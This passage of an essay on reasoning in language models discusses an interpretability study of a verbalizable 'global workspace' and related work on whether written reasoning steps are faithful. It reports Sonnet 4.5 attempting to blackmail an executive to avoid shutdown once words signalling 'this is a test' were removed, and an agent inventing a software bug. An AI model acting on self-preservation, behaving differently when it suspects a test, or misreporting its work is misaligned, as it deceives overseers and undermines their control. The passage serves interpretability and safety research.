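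Gurnee's team suggests that we could define a language model's automatic tasks as the ones that don't need the J-space. Automatic tasks would then survive its removal by definition, which would make the result less interesting. The experiments with Spanish and line lengths are better evidence, because both kinds of task use the same information in them.

Another experiment suggests that the J-space also helps a model hold back an answer. The researchers gave the model sentences that implied a word without using it. For one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, they asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space's range hardly affected the model's ability to name the country. But when it was supposed to name a different one, it said France about five times as often as before. A person avoiding an answer similarly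 uses her knowledge of the answer as a reason to say something else.

### What the lens leaves out

The lens can only name concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary, so it shows "prompt injection", for example, as two separate words. The researchers can't make sense of some of its readings, and they don't know whether the early layers lack such content or the lens fails to find it.

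A more serious limit for the question of reasoning is that the lens produces an unstructured list of words. Gurnee's team points out that a reading with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects the three. A premise has to be a claim, such as "the animal is a spider", and the word "spider" alone isn't one. The J-space may contain the sentence-like structure that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require, but these experiments don't reveal it.

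Anthropic asked outside researchers to comment on the study and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop the theory that inspired the study. The theory holds that the brain has many specialized systems that work largely in isolation, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can use. Dehaene and Naccache call the study a landmark and think that the J-space meets their criterion of making information globally available.

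Dehaene and Naccache also describe several differences from the brain. The brain keeps a thought active through loops of connections, whereas a transformer passes each token through its layers once, though it can continue by writing more tokens. The J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts, while people can hold three or four items in mind. Later tests lowered this estimate. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six at any point, and one or two in any single layer.

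Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests that matter morally, are more cautious in their commentary. They find strong evidence that some of the model's states are available for report and reasoning, but they are less sure that these states belong to one connected system. The lens selects patterns that affect the model's output, so it would tend to find such patterns even if each affected the output by a separate route. This matters for the distinction between a person and her parts, because there is more reason to credit the conclusion to the model as a whole if the available states interact and guide one another than if they belong to separate mechanisms.

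Neel Nanda is convinced that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory. But he expects the lens to help mostly with finding what a model is keeping track of, and less with finding how the model computes it. The spider experiment shows that the model represents the animal and that a later step uses this representation. It doesn't show the rule by which the model gets from the animal to the number of legs.

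Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The results for typing errors and for tasks in several languages held up, but those for poetry and arithmetic did not. Nanda thinks this could be due to mistakes in the replication or to the model being weaker.

On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. A model might have a general pattern for "French things" and another for "capital cities", and adding the two could yield "Paris" directly, with no step from France to its capital. Swapping "France" for "China" would then push the model toward "Beijing" without showing that it had reasoned in steps. The earlier effect of swapping the middle step counts against this explanation in Claude, but nothing yet rules it out in Qwen.

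### Written steps

A model can also make results available by writing out its reasoning, much as a person who can't keep a long calculation in her head can make notes on paper. The removal test supports this comparison, since Sonnet 4.5 without its J-space did much better on school math problems when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer at once.

The content of the steps may not always be what helps, as Valmeekam and Kambhampati's experiment with irrelevant steps suggested. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers to write rows of dots before answering. One task was to decide whether any three items in a list added up to zero. With the dots, the models could solve problems that they couldn't solve by answering immediately.

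A row of dots contains no premises, but each dot gives the network another position at which to compute. The extra positions help when a problem splits into parts that the network can work on at the same time, such as checking different sets of three numbers. They don't help in the same way when each step needs the result of the one before, because a dot can't record that result. The models also needed special training to benefit from the dots. The experiment shows that writing more can help for reasons unrelated to the text's meaning, but it doesn't show that all written reasoning works this way.

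Other researchers test whether changing the written steps changes the answer. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. This changed the final answer often on some tasks but rarely on others. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), Jiachen Zhao and colleagues scored individual steps by how much they affected the answer. On a set of competition math problems, only about 2% of the steps written by a Qwen 2.5 model scored 0.7 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

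A step with a low score may still be part of the model's reasoning. Someone who checks a sum twice could skip the second check without changing her answer, but that check is still part of her reasoning. Several steps may also support the same conclusion, so that no single one is essential. But the low scores do show that we can't assume a model reached its answer by the steps it wrote down, just as we couldn't when Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59.

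These experiments used models that developers have since replaced. Sébastien Bubeck's objection to the Apple puzzle study has some force here too. Developers now train models much more heavily to solve long problems in writing, so the written steps may matter more than they did in 2023. The steps almost have to matter when a problem is too long for a model to solve without writing them out.

But *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a failure by Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, on a geometry problem whose answer was 24. The model derived 24 several times but kept writing 48. It noticed the mistake, wrote in increasingly frustrated language that the answer was 24, and then gave 48 as its final answer. This is only one case, chosen because it was odd, but it shows that a recent model can derive and write down the right conclusion and still fail to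 act on it. It comes close to a real example of the person Hlobil described, who draws a conclusion while judging the inference to be bad.

### Correcting a bad step

A reasoner should also be able to give up a step when it learns that the step is wrong. Gurnee's team has some evidence about this from an experiment with another purpose. They wrote the beginning of Sonnet 4.5's reply and let the model continue. Sometimes the beginning contained a factual error, such as the wrong capital city, or had someone choose an option that made no sense for them, such as a campaigner against high living costs choosing to raise food prices. The model nearly always corrected itself or stopped, and it argued for the mistake only 3% of the time.

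The researchers also took questions with no agreed answer, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap, and started the model's reply with a choice it had earlier rejected. This time the model argued for that choice in 88% of cases. The lens showed the word "BUT" just after the choice, which may reflect an objection, but no objection appeared in the written reply.

The difference suggests that the model responds to a statement being false, rather than always justifying whatever is in its own reply. But correcting a capital city may only require retrieving the right one. Revising a step of reasoning would require detecting that the premises don't support the conclusion, even when the model has no information about whether the conclusion is true.

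Words such as "false" and "although" appeared in the J-space after errors, but it is also unclear whether they helped to cause the corrections or only accompanied them. Removing them and seeing whether the model still corrected itself would help to decide this, but the researchers don't report doing so.

In another experiment, the researchers did remove words that seemed to stand for a conclusion the model had drawn. Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it a chance to blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early on, and the model wrote that the situation was a test in 71% of runs. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed these and similar words from the J-space, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs and said that the situation was a test in 3%.

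Here the model seems to use a conclusion as a reason for a decision. If the emails are fake, neither the executive nor the shutdown is real. Nanda raises the simpler possibility that the removal mainly stopped the model from writing that it was being tested, and that the absence of those sentences changed what it wrote next. He still expects some real effect, because before the removal the model never attempted blackmail, even in the runs where it didn't mention a test.

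The swaps could also better test whether a correction works through a rule. Suppose a model reads that every shop on Mill Street closes on Mondays, that the bakery is on Mill Street and that today is Monday, and concludes that the bakery is shut. If someone then tells it that the bakery has moved to another street, it should give up that conclusion. Researchers could then restore only the model's earlier state for the bakery's location. If the conclusion returned, the correction would have worked by changing a premise while the rule stayed the same. If it did not return, the new sentence might have affected the answer in some other way, such as through a tendency to agree with the user's last statement.

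### How close this comes to taking

A premise can cause a conclusion and be available for other uses without meeting the taking condition. After the swap in the spider experiment, the prompt still describes an animal that spins webs, which ants don't do. A person who took the web as her evidence would notice that "ant" didn't fit, but the model answered "6". This is not quite a fair test, because the researchers held the swap in place at every token, so the model could not undo it. But it shows that the step from animal to legs can happen without any judgement that the earlier step was a good one.

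The closest thing to such a judgement appeared when the researchers told a model not to think about something while it copied out a sentence. The forbidden word usually appeared in the J-space anyway. In the finished version of Sonnet 4.5, words beginning with "fail" also appeared there in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%. Before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither "damn" nor the "fail" words appeared when the researchers told the model to think about the word.

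Dehaene and Naccache read this as an early sign of self-monitoring, their other criterion for consciousness. Gurnee's team is more tentative, since it hasn't shown that the failure itself, rather than the instruction, brings up these words. Nothing suggests that the words help the model do better. To meet the taking condition, such a state would have to respond to whether a step was good and affect whether the model drew the conclusion.

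A training experiment links what a model would say about its reasons to what it does. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with relevant ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to summarize the progress of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and made one up. On a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real, the model's average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed words such as "honest" and "ethical" from its J-space, the score rose to 0.22.

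So training a model to give certain reasons when asked can change how it acts when nobody asks, and the change depends on states that it could put into words. The logic device is more limited, because its rule would work the same whatever anyone taught it to say about the rule. But having "honest" active may just make honest sentences more likely, as a reminder on the wall might do for a person, without the model judging that honesty is a reason to admit the bug was invented.
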